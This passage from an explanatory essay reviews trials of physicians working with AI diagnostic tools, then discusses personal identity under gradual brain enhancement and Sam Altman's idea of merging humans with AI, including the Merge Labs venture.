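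Yet in 48 decisions, the physicians had started with the right answer when CORA was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 692 times, or 94 per cent of the time. The physicians' knowledge could have raised the team's accuracy up to 6.5 percentage points above CORA's, but their choices about when to use it left the team about 5 points below CORA.

| Study | People alone | Team | AI alone | Human's marginal contribution |
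|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 55 | 69 | 73 | −4 |
| Bird images, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 81 | 90 | 73 | +17 |
| Goh and colleagues | 74 | 76 | 92 | −16 |
| Everett and colleagues | 75 | 82–85 | 87–90 | −2 to −8 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71 | 83 | 87.5 | −5 |

Scores are percentages, but they measure different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In Everett's trial, the difference between the team and the AI may be due to chance.

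Even an excellent AI may not improve its user's diagnoses. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that detects a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. The software recognised all 100 severe cases. Five cardiologists read the same scans with and without it, and their rates of diagnosis did not improve, although they worked faster, agreed with one another more and referred more patients for further tests. The paper's listed affiliations include Echo IQ, a company that sells such software and would have had little reason to want a finding of no improvement in diagnosis.

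### When the human adds something the AI missed

A doctor writing a treatment plan can add to the AI's answer without rejecting any of it, which isn't possible when choosing one answer to a multiple-choice question. A trial from April 2026, added in a revision of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), tested this with 101 American general physicians. The cases came from real messages in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in advance, and the scoring penalised both harmful recommendations and omissions.

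Physicians wrote better plans with access to AI than without it, but their plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. Physicians who used the chatbot sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and GPT-5.4's advice. They must therefore have thought of useful things that the AI's replies lacked.

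This is the best recent evidence in medicine that people still have something to add, but it has two weaknesses. First, the comparison is with the advice GPT-5.4 gave in response to the physicians' brief questions, and it may do better when questioned more thoroughly. Second, another AI can also fill gaps. Wu and colleagues found that models from different companies reviewed one another's plans better than a model reviewed its own, apparently because they made different mistakes. A doctor who is useful because they make different mistakes from the AI therefore has to compete with every other AI that also makes different mistakes.

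### Could better tools and training fix this?

Everett's results and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* both support the reply that these trials tested clumsy tools rather than the limits of what people and AI can do together. In the latter, a radiology experiment, the form of the AI's advice greatly affected diagnostic accuracy. Physicians who received a standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses did not clearly do better than those who received no advice.

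But citations that help people accept good advice may also help them accept bad advice. In the skin study, physicians took CORA's correct answer 77 per cent of the time when they thought a cited passage supported it, and 34 per cent when they thought none did. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not deliberately vary the citations, but the results suggest that physicians treated a relevant-looking source as proof.

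Another option is to take the choice away from the doctor. Everett and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Bryan Wilder and two other computer scientists trained a model to be strongest where pathologists were weakest, and to learn when to ask them. People could then improve the results even if they remained bad at overruling the model. But they would keep some capability and lose control, because the machine would decide when they had a say.

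Better tools and training will matter less as AI improves. When an AI's accuracy rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the ratio of right to wrong answers that a doctor has to beat rises from 9 to 99. Training is unlikely to make her eleven times better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. She would also have to keep her own skills while relying on the AI, and that reliance may erode them.

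### What the doctor can see

People also know things the AI has no access to. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their trial as support for letting AI diagnose patients unsupervised. Experienced clinicians had written the cases, so they had already asked the questions, examined the patient and picked out what mattered. A doctor in her surgery has to do all this herself. She may notice that a man winces as he sits down, or that his wife answers every question for him.

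An AI can follow some of this if it takes part in the consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial in which physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 65 per cent of consultations without the AI and 75 per cent with it. Access to cameras, microphones and complete medical records would further reduce the doctor's advantage. So this reply also weakens as AI improves, though its strength depends more on what hospitals connect to the AI than on how capable the AI is. The patient keeps his advantage longer than the doctor does, because only he can feel his symptoms.

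### Errors that matter more than others, and who answers for them

The doctor who lowered the score from 90 to 88 may still have been worth including. If her 4 corrections caught cancers and her 6 mistakes each led to an unnecessary blood test, most patients would want her there. Vaccaro and colleagues argue more generally that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. So far the evidence in medicine is not encouraging. Wu weighted a severe harm 24 times as heavily as a mild one, and physicians with AI still scored below the leading models. As with accuracy, when an AI gets better at avoiding the worst errors, there are fewer of them for a person to catch.

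Accountability is a different kind of reason to keep a doctor involved. If a treatment goes wrong, the patient can ask a doctor to explain herself, sue her, or complain to the body that licenses her. None of this means much for software, although a court could order the company behind it to pay. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review AI output and take responsibility for all of it. A society might insist on this no matter how accurate AI became, just as it might want a human judge to pass sentence even if a program could predict the sentence perfectly.

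A person can take responsibility for a decision only if she had a real chance to change it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system she barely controls, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. A doctor who signs hundreds of AI reports a day, too quickly to check them, is in that position. A more accurate AI makes her position worse because disagreeing with it becomes riskier. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will have a hard time defending herself, so her safest course is always to agree. The patient could still sue her, but her review would have no effect on the treatment.

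An accuracy score also doesn't measure the patient's preferences. Some people want a human doctor, though perhaps less than doctors hope. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of earlier studies, patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers and found them more useful than physicians' answers.

The other kind concerns what the treatment is for. One of Wu's cases is a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had a severe reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug. The next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. The specialists' ratings can help identify the safest plan. The example answer that scored well recommended stopping the infusions and referring her to an allergy specialist. But the ratings can't determine how much risk she should accept for a chance of more time. A better AI could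 estimate the risk more precisely, but the choice would still depend on what she wants from the time she has left. Of all the replies, this one weakens least as AI improves, but it supports only the patient's role in setting the goal, not the doctor's role.

### How far this applies to a merged mind

The physicians in all these trials read the AI's advice on a screen and then decided what to do with it. Nobody has run a comparable trial with a brain and an AI joined into one mind, and some of what went wrong might not happen after a merger. A physician who sends two short messages and overlooks half of the reply loses information that a direct connection might carry. The AI might also detect from her brain activity how sure she was, and give her judgment more weight when she had good reason to be confident.

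The arithmetic of overruling applies to any two sources of judgement that sometimes disagree, so it would be the same whether a screen or an implant connected them. A merged physician would still need some way to tell which source was right. She might find this harder than Chanda's volunteers did, because they wrote down their own answer before seeing CORA's and so always knew which was theirs.

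## A person enhanced step by step, and whether that person survives

The physicians in those trials kept the same minds, but a merger would change the mind itself, and an accuracy score can't show whether the person who agreed to it still exists afterwards. The philosopher Susan Schneider presents this worry as a shopping decision.

### The customer at the Center for Mind Design

*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes an imaginary medical enhancement shop in 2045, the Center for Mind Design. One product, Human Calculator, gives the buyer the mathematical abilities of a savant. Another, Zen Garden, gives the meditative states of a Zen master. A bundle named Merge, still in clinical trials, would gradually augment all of a customer's mental functions and transfer them to the cloud over five years. Schneider had already used the shop in her book *Artificial You* (2019).

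In *The Future of the Mind*, a talk on the website Edge, Schneider describes a slower version. Someone adds a chip to improve her working memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and keeps going. Schneider asks at what point the person will no longer be herself.

Schneider shares many of the aims of transhumanists, who want technology to give people much longer lives and greater intelligence, but she doubts that people who enhance themselves would survive to enjoy these benefits. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book, warns that they may end their lives without knowing it. This could happen even if the surgery were safe and nobody misused the chips. An essential property is one that a thing must have for as long as it exists, so a person who loses one through enhancement stops existing, even if the resulting being is more intelligent.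 People considering enhancement therefore need to know first which of their properties are essential.

Suppose the customer is Ruth, a piano teacher, who buys her first upgrade at 30 and another every year.

### Replacement, removal and dilution

Three different things could happen to Ruth's brain, and discussions of merging often fail to distinguish them. In gradual replacement, a surgeon takes out a small piece of brain and puts in an artificial piece that does the same job. In removal, the surgeon takes out a piece and nothing takes over its job. In dilution, the shop adds AI capacity without taking out any tissue, so the brain becomes a smaller part of a larger whole. Merge would involve both dilution, when it augments a function, and replacement, when it transfers that function to the cloud.

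Let the brain's processing be 100 units, and suppose that each upgrade adds 10 per cent to whatever total Ruth has reached. After *n* upgrades:

*brain's share = 1 / 1.1ⁿ*

The share falls below half with the 8th upgrade and below a tenth with the 25th. After the 49th, when Ruth is 78, it is 0.94 per cent, although she has lost no neurons except through ordinary ageing.

| After 49 steps | Brain's processing | Total processing | Brain's share |
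|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, 1 unit at a time | 51 | 100 | 51% |
| Removal, 1 unit at a time | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Dilution, adding 10% of the total each time | 100 | about 10,670 | 0.9% |

Removing part of the brain does the most obvious harm, yet the brain still makes up 100 per cent of what remains, so a fall in its share is not the same as damage.

Each of Ruth's upgrades is small compared with the mind she has when she buys it, but the later ones are large compared with her original brain. The 49th alone adds nearly ten brains' worth of processing. Her brain's share of the total shrinks quickly only because each upgrade builds on those before it. If every upgrade had instead added 10 per cent of her original brain, the brain would still have about 17 per cent of the total after 49 upgrades, and it would take 991 to push it below 1 per cent.

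The example is modest compared with Ray Kurzweil's predictions. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, reviewed in The New Republic's *The Prophet*, he predicts that people will expand their intelligence by a factor of millions by 2045. If each upgrade increased intelligence by 10 per cent, a factor of one million would take 145 upgrades.

### Five accounts of what has to last

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, cited in David Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014), 34 per cent leaned towards a psychological account and 17 per cent towards a biological one. Another 12 per cent thought identity depends on some further fact, and the rest were undecided or gave other answers.

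If Ruth is an immaterial soul, she survives as long as her soul stays with the enhanced brain and body. Someone who believes in souls should worry less about dilution than about replacement, because dilution leaves the brain in place. But nobody has proposed a way to check whether the soul has stayed.

If Ruth is her body and brain, as brain-based materialists think, her thinking cannot move to another material. Replacement would then kill her at some point in the series. With dilution, she would still be alive inside her skull after 49 upgrades, with a lot of machinery attached.

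On psychological accounts, Ruth survives if enough of her memories, beliefs and character carry over in the right way, whatever she is made of. Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd add that a person needs a story that ties her life together. Turner and Schneider apply this requirement to lifelogs, in which software edits pictures from a wearable camera into a record of someone's life. A lifelog can preserve memories that the wearer would otherwise lose, which strengthens psychological continuity. But if the software also composes the story, the wearer is no longer its author. Turner and Schneider leave open whether that weakens her identity or merely helps her tell the story. Ruth's AI part could compose the story of her whole life, so the question would matter much more for her.

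Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom hold a computational version of the psychological account, which Schneider calls patternism. According to patternists, Ruth is the pattern of information processing her brain carries out, and she can survive a change of material if the pattern continues. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream.

Nautilus illustrates the best-known difficulty for patternism with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. After the scan, the android wakes up elsewhere with Jake's memories, but the man in the scanner is still alive and still has the tumour. Both have the same pattern, but they can't both be Jake. Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow one continuous path through space and time, which would make the man in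 the scanner Jake and the android an impostor.

Ruth seems to meet that requirement, since she walks out of every appointment. But dilution creates a new version of Jake's problem. By the 49th upgrade, more than 99 per cent of her processing runs on hardware whose contents the company could copy. If it did, two systems would each contain nearly all of Ruth, and only one would include her brain. Anyone who says only that one is Ruth has accepted that her brain matters more than its share of the processing, now less than 1 per cent, would suggest.

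Turner and Schneider also object that a program is abstract, like an equation, with no location and no ability to cause anything, while a mind exists in time and moves a body. A patternist can fairly answer that Ruth is a running program rather than the program as written. But each run takes place on particular hardware, so the patternist still has to explain which run is Ruth when there are two.

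Finally, some philosophers think there is no lasting self. David Hume looked for one and found only bundles of impressions, and Buddhists have taught something similar. If they are right, Ruth has no lasting self to preserve, and she might decide on other grounds, such as how much suffering the future being would feel or prevent.

Brain-based materialism and the psychological account both allow Ruth to survive dilution, but they disagree about whether she needs her brain. If she is her brain, she can't survive without it, though she may live on as a small and possibly idle part of a system that does nearly all its thinking without her. If she is the memories and character of the whole system, she may be thriving, but the company could unplug the brain and lose very little of her.

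*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* finds a similar tension in the reasons people give for wanting to merge. They want to survive into the future. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, the article says this survival matters only if a person is more than a pattern. But their argument that they could survive a change of material assumes that a person is just a pattern. Someone who believes this might still value the pattern's future, as people can value the future of a family or an orchestra, but that is a weaker motive than wanting to stay alive.

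### Kurzweil's and Chalmers's case for survival

Kurzweil (2012), in *This is your brain on neural implants*, starts with a case in which he thinks the person does not survive. A group scans you while you sleep and builds a copy, You 2, who wakes up delighted with its new body. Your friends are happy too. Then someone asks to dispose of the old you, and you refuse. Kurzweil concludes that You 2 is somebody else.

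Suppose a surgeon replaces a very small part of your brain with a device. Your memory improves, and nobody has a good reason to call you a different person. You have another part replaced, then another, until none of the original remains. There were never two of you, so Kurzweil thinks you are still there. Yet he notices that the final result is equivalent to You 2, whom he has just called someone else.

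In Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), Ray Kurzweil reasoned that a copy of him would not be him, and that gradual replacement ends with the equivalent of the copy, so gradual replacement "also means the end of me". This puzzled him, because his body's natural turnover seemed to be replacing him all the time. By 2012 he had reached the opposite conclusion and treated that turnover as the solution. He writes that cells in the lining of the small intestine last about a week, and that although neurons persist, their molecules turn over within a month. If people survive that, he argues, they should survive a gradual change to artificial parts.

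Kurzweil overstates natural turnover in the brain. A neuron normally keeps its DNA for life, and researchers have found proteins in rats' brains that last for more than a year. But his argument requires only a good deal of turnover, which does occur. Its weakness is that natural turnover replaces molecules with others that do the same job, so it doesn't make the brain bigger or cleverer.

Chalmers makes the case more carefully. He thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their "biological core entirely". His example is Dave, who has 1 per cent of his brain replaced every month for 100 months. Each silicon circuit responds to every input exactly as the old tissue would have done, which makes the new brain a functional isomorph of the old one. The argument runs:

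1. After each replacement, Dave is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If that is true of all 100 replacements, Dave at the end is the same person as Dave at the start.
3. So Dave survives.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing a particular 1 per cent of Dave kills him. Chalmers would then divide that 1 per cent into smaller pieces, until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron kills Dave. Neurons die in everyone, so people might be dying this way without noticing.

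A critic can reply that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave gradually ceases to exist over the 100 months, much as a man gradually goes bald. Chalmers admits that this is possible but sees no reason to believe it. He also thinks this view would suggest that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain is slowly killing everyone.

Dave's survival would be worth little if the silicon Dave felt nothing, so Chalmers argues separately that he would stay conscious. If replacement destroyed Dave's consciousness, it would have to vanish suddenly or fade. A sudden loss would mean that replacing one tiny part had ended it. If it faded, some people would go about their lives "swearing that nothing has changed" even though their experience had shrunk, perhaps to black and white. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe. He also supposes that Dave stays awake throughout, so that a single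 stream of consciousness connects the original Dave to the silicon one.

Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and would choose it over staying in an increasingly slow biological body. He is much less sure that a person would survive if their brain were scanned and destroyed and a copy started, and says he would hesitate before agreeing to this.

### Why the case for Dave does not settle the case of Ruth

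Chalmers's argument depends on the new parts doing exactly what the old ones did. Dave behaves as he would have without the surgery, and if he couldn't see or hear it happening, he might not notice it. Ruth, however, buys upgrades because she expects them to make a noticeable difference.

The argument about consciousness does not apply directly to Ruth, because she has lost no brain tissue and there is no obvious reason for her brain to stop producing experience. The doubt is about the other 99 per cent, which might feel nothing. If it does feel something, that experience might or might not belong to the same subject as her brain's. Sutskever's proposal to make people part AI raises the same question.

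The argument about identity is still valid here, but its first premise needs new support. Dave's replacements preserve his memories and character because they preserve everything his brain does. An upgrade that gives Ruth new abilities might also change what she enjoys, whom she finds interesting and how patient she is with beginners. Chalmers treats enhancement as a separate question for this reason. He writes that if someone overhauled his mind one component at a time, and each stage had "reasonable psychological continuity" with the one before, it would be reasonable to think that he survived. The design of Dave's replacements guarantees this continuity, but someone would have to check for it at each of Ruth's upgrades.

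It is also unclear how much a chain of acceptable steps can prove. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness, the direct links between a person at two times, from continuity, which needs only overlapping chains of strong links. Suppose that each upgrade preserves 95 per cent of the memories, attachments and habits that Ruth had before it, and that none of them come back. The proportion left at 78 is:

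*0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.08*

Each year's Ruth closely resembles the last, so she is psychologically continuous with her 30-year-old self, but only 8 per cent of that self's psychology is left. People who care about continuity can say that she has survived, while people who care about connectedness will say that little of her has. The second group doesn't need to identify any one upgrade that caused the loss.

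Dilution need not cause a psychological loss of 5 per cent a year. A chip that only did arithmetic might leave all of Ruth's attachments intact, and one that improved her memory could make her more connected to her younger self than most people of 78 are. Her brain's share of the processing would be 0.9 per cent in all these cases. Because dilution and psychological loss are separate quantities, a customer would want to know both.

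Kurzweil moves from replacement to augmentation without a new argument. For most of his essay, surgeons preserve every pattern in the brain. In the last sentence he predicts "gradual replacement and augmentation" until most thinking happens in the cloud. His comparison with a stream fits replacement well, because a stream keeps its shape while the water changes, but it fits augmentation less well. A stream that joins the Amazon keeps all its water, at least for a while, yet nobody would say that the Amazon is that stream.

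Following Turner and Schneider's advice leads to dilution. Since brain-based materialism might be true, they think AI components should "supplement the workings of intact brain tissue", not destroy it or take over its work. Ruth has followed this advice through all 49 upgrades. Turner and Schneider add that a very radical enhancement of this kind might still end a person's existence, depending on what her essential properties are. They also want regulators to make sellers tell customers about the dispute over identity, much as genetics counsellors explain a test's implications before a patient takes it. This would help Ruth make an informed choice, although the counsellor could not tell her which account of identity was true.

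### Agar's argument about losing what one values

Someone can survive and still lose most of what made survival worthwhile. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Truly Human Enhancement* that this is a serious risk of radical enhancement, which he defines as improvement far beyond current human abilities. He accepts more moderate enhancements.

John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, sets out Agar's reasoning in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). It starts with autobiographical memory, a person's memory of the events of her own life. The brain keeps an outline of these events and fills it in from present knowledge, skills and interests. Agar gives the example of Ronald Reagan, who reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar speculates that the outlines of his memories of the presidency may have survived, but that Reagan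 had lost too much of the background knowledge he needed to fill them in.

An enhanced person could look up anything in her past, but might not care enough to do so. Danaher was proud of having cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote, but an enhanced Danaher would find the same ride easy. Agar also cites Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, who grows up in a society with sixteenth-century technology and later becomes able to sense radio waves and switch off pain. She gradually loses interest in who she used to be.

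*Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (Agar 2014) gives examples from ordinary life, such as love for a spouse and a lifelong passion for Jane Austen's novels. People read Austen for what she tells them about human beings. Ruth's example might be the afternoon when a nervous pupil first played a Schubert waltz to the end. At 78 she can recall every note and the colour of the boy's jumper, but the performance may interest her about as much as a toddler's scribble interests a professional painter.

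*Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* explains why the upgrades could threaten the self. If they would stop Ruth from caring about the people and commitments that are central to her, then whoever benefits may not really be her, and she has less reason to want the upgrades. But the paper does not conclude that she should resist every change, because some radical changes might reveal who a person truly is.

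Agar claims only that radical enhancement could have this effect, and his evidence for even that is thin. Anaplian is fictional, and her old society was backward and patriarchal, which gives her other reasons to lose interest in it. Ruth gains abilities rather than losing them as Reagan did. Some people who become far better at something remain fond of their first attempts, as a concert pianist may treasure the memory of a bad school recital. No radically enhanced people exist, so nobody has studied their values.

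His argument also applies whether or not the customer survives in the strict sense. Danaher distinguishes metaphysical identity, which makes someone the same person, from evaluative identity, which makes her continued existence worthwhile to her. Ruth could keep her metaphysical identity but lose her evaluative identity. An argument like Chalmers's, even if it succeeded for upgrades, would show only that she keeps her metaphysical identity.

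### Children outgrow their earlier minds too

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have an answer to Agar. Children lose interest in climbing trees and playing hide-and-seek as they grow up, yet most adults are glad that they grew up. If that change was good for them, they need a reason to refuse another like it.

*Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), also by Danaher, describes Agar's response. Agar defines adulthood by its role in a life. An adult can make final plans, and no one is a higher authority on her basic values. A child's plans lack this authority because childhood is preparation for something else, so responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however good her reasons sound. An adult who expects radical enhancement becomes a child again in this sense, since the enhanced person will judge her marriage and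 career by values she can't predict. She also has no posthuman parents to guide her.

Worse, the enhanced person may want another enhancement, and then another. Agar worries that she would never reach adulthood. Ruth's 49 upgrades fit this description well. At 50 she already expects the Ruth of 51 to know better, so the plans she makes in any year are never final. Musk hopes that humans will provide an AI with its goals, but someone who expects her next version to overrule her can provide only provisional goals.

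Danaher objects that Agar comes close to defining adulthood as the stage after which no further change of values is desirable, and so decides the question in advance. He also doubts that any one period of life has authority over the others. Although people undergoing the change would have no parents to guide them through it, the first to undergo it could guide those who come later.

In his letter, Agar replies that an adult's authority comes from her rational capacities. This makes his position less arbitrary but more awkward, because an enhanced person would have greater capacities and so, apparently, more authority. Agar avoids this problem by making the enhanced self's authority depend on whether a person chooses enhancement. Most children want to grow up, so their future selves have a claim on them. An adult who doesn't intend to become posthuman can ignore what a posthuman would think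 of her love for Austen. This is a good defence for someone who likes her life as it is, but it offers little to Ruth, who wants the upgrades and is asking whether she should.

Danaher also asks why the change could not be gradual, with strong links between one stage and the next. Agar answers that dementia is no less undesirable when it comes on slowly. He is right that a bad change does not become good by being gradual, but everyone agrees that dementia is bad, whereas people disagree about enhancement. The comparison works better against customers who are reassured because each step is small, since people with dementia also change a little at a time.

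Whether radical enhancement is worth the risk also depends on the alternative. If Ruth had a fatal illness and could escape it only by radical enhancement, even a small chance of surviving might be worth taking. Agar agrees, and compares the choice to jumping from a car heading for a cliff. But he would still prefer moderate enhancement where it is available, and he does not think his argument gives any reason to reject much longer human lives.

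### Whether the brain's share is the right thing to measure

The figure of 0.9 per cent may be less alarming than it sounds, because size is a poor guide to importance even inside an ordinary brain. The cerebellum has roughly 80 per cent of the brain's neurons. A few people have been born without one, and although they usually have trouble with movement, speech and some kinds of thinking, nobody thinks four fifths of the person is missing. The midbrain cells that release dopamine number only about half a million out of 86 billion, but when Parkinson's disease kills many of them, people struggle to move and can lose their motivation.

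By analogy, Ruth's brain could remain central while doing less than 1 per cent of the processing. It might decide what the larger system pursues, hold the memories that the rest is organised around, or be the only part that feels anything. As the AI part grows, her brain's small contribution might even have a greater effect, because it would direct a larger system.

This is only partly reassuring, because the dopamine cells matter only because the rest of the brain evolved to depend on them. Ruth's AI part will depend on her brain only if its designers build it that way and keep it that way through 49 upgrades, even though a version that didn't wait for her brain might sell better. Her brain's share of processing is therefore the wrong measure, but a falling share can still be a warning, because as more of the system develops without the brain, there are more places where a decision could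 bypass it.

Disconnecting Ruth's brain for a day would be a more informative test. If that changed what the system wanted or which friends it recognised, the brain was central, however small a part of the system it was. If nothing changed, the brain might still have been the only part with any experience.

"Processing" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a tool's work or a person's own thinking. A woman who rents time on a supercomputer to forecast the weather does not become a tiny part of the supercomputer, because the forecasting is not her thinking. If Ruth's AI part is only a tool, her brain is still her whole mind and nothing has been diluted. The brain's share matters only if the AI's processing has become part of her mind, and then a supporter of merging can say that Ruth has grown. Calling the dilution a loss assumes that the original part is the real Ruth.

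### What "I am still me" can prove

The obvious way to find out is to ask her. Suppose Ruth, at 78, sincerely says that she remembers her childhood, loves her husband and has no doubt that she is the woman who first walked into the shop.

Turner and Schneider point out that a perfect copy would say the same, since it would have the same memories and traits. The force of any evidence depends on how much likelier it is if a claim is true than if it is false:

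*odds after the report = odds before × P(report if she survived) / P(report if she did not)*

If an enhanced being would say "I am still me" whether or not the original person survived, its saying so is not evidence of survival. Dave would say it either way, because his circuits are designed to produce whatever words his brain would have produced. Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading happens, most people will come to believe it preserves their friends, and that doubting it will seem "faintly ridiculous". He may well be right, but their belief would rest on reports that Dave would give even if the original person had not survived.

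Ruth's case is less clear because an upgrade can change what she says. She might report that she hardly recognises the piano teacher in her memories. That would be some evidence that Agar's fears had come true, and a company selling upgrades should want to know about it, but it would not show that she was a different person. People who say "I'm not that woman any more" after a divorce or a religious conversion mean that they have changed, and a person must still exist to have changed.

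Schneider thinks patients' reports could at least reveal whether chips support consciousness. In her chip test, surgeons replace tissue with a chip in a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of experience, and researchers check whether the patient reports a loss. If a patient said that half her visual field had gone dark, that would be strong evidence that the chip had failed. But if a chip copied the tissue's outputs perfectly, the patient would report normal vision whatever she experienced, so the test is better at detecting chips that fail than at confirming that a chip works. The test is even less informative about dilution, in which surgeons remove nothing.

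It is also unclear which part of Ruth is speaking. Her AI part has had 48 years to learn how she talks and could produce the sentence without her brain, much as Grok drafts messages for Bradford Smith. Her sense of having meant it would not show which part produced it, since the volunteers with the fake brain-computer interface felt that they had intended movements a program had made. And when she compares herself with the 30-year-old Ruth, she relies on memories that the enhanced system fills in with its present knowledge and interests, which can hide how much she has changed.

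Dilution allows one experiment that replacement rules out, because the original brain is still there to question. Suppose the company switches off the AI for an afternoon. A bewildered woman of 78 might remember little of her recent life and be unable to follow thoughts she had that morning, but she would probably say she was Ruth. When the AI came back on, the larger mind would also say it was Ruth. Both would be sincere, and they might disagree about whether the company should have switched the AI back on.

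## Altman's merge and the effect of competition on the human share

Ruth bought her upgrades because she wanted them. Sam Altman, D. Scott Phoenix and many technology investors expect competition to push people into merging with AI, since those who refuse will lose out to those who accept. If they are right, that pressure will continue after the merger, because a merged person who lets her AI part decide without waiting for her brain can get more done than one who doesn't.

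### The biological bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup, hands over control and then has no further role. In 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was increasingly probable. In April 2025 he repeated the idea but did not say he hoped it was wrong. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes both posts.

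Altman used the same image in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He guessed that people could either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or work out what a successful merge looks like. He favored merging because he thought two species would fight if both wanted to be dominant and only one could be. He preferred a single team whose members all care about one another's well-being.

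Altman used "merge" loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain, or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist, and that he had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop.

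These are strange examples for someone who recommends merging, because in each of them the machine directs the person, who has already lost some control. If the early merge looks like this, people who merge more fully might still become bootloaders, only more slowly.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* claims that even Altman's good scenario would mean the complete disappearance of humanity. Altman's essay instead offers merging as the alternative to fading away, so the critic's conclusion follows only if merged people later lose their human part. The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with a more recent statement in which Altman said he wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The two statements are compatible if a merged person counts as an augmented one, which depends on what her brain still does.

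Altman's argument also leaves out conflict among merged people. Joining humans to AI might stop them from fighting as two species, but merged people would still compete with one another for jobs, customers and territory, as unmerged people do now. Altman gives no reason to expect them to be kinder to one another than unmerged people are.

### What Merge Labs has announced

In January 2026 Altman and five co-founders launched Merge Labs to build the connection. The company raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game developer Gabe Newell and others. According to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026), it thinks about its work "in decades rather than years".

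Its founders believe that existing implants reach too little of the brain. Electrodes go in a few millimetres at most and pick up only nearby cells, whereas ultrasound passes through many centimetres of tissue. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) explains that high-frequency sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells, which reveals the blood's speed and direction. Active brain cells draw more blood, so changes in flow show roughly where the activity is.

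Blood is an indirect signal, though, and it responds more slowly than the cells do. Sumner Norman, one of the founders, says ultrasound can resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre, but a cube of brain tissue that wide holds dozens of neurons. Merge Labs therefore also hopes to put proteins into neurons to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound.

The company has not said how it would get the proteins there. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* presumes it would use gene therapy, and notes that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Making enough of the therapy for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might have to sit under the skull, on the membrane around the brain, and only later versions might work from outside. Core Memory's writer introduced Altman to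 Norman, and so is not a detached observer, but is frank about how much of the technology does not exist yet.

By October 2026, Merge Labs had still not said publicly which medical or commercial uses it had in mind, according to Infobae. Some of its founders had earlier tested ultrasound at Forest Neurotech, a non-profit, where they detected signals related to hearing in patients with brain injuries. Another Forest founder, Will Biederman, now runs a rival, Bridge Neurotech, which wants to make a wearable device. *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge is recruiting healthy adults for its first human study. The device will measure their brain activity while they do simple tasks, which is far short of sharing thoughts with an AI.

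Not all the founders share Altman's reasons for merging. Alex Blania told Core Memory that a brain device matters as much as human-level AI because it would make the technology "meaningful to us" and widen people's experience of the universe. He wants people to imagine and understand more, which a person could want even without competitors.

AI would also have a large part in working out what the user wants. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes software that can "interpret intent" and work reliably with limited and noisy signals. The noisier the signal, the more the software has to rely on its own expectations. Suppose a woman can choose between two options, A and B, and the AI is 95 per cent confident that she wants A. Her brain signal indicates B, but such signals are right only 80 per cent of the time. The odds that she wants A are:

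*(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 19 × 0.25 = 4.75 to 1*

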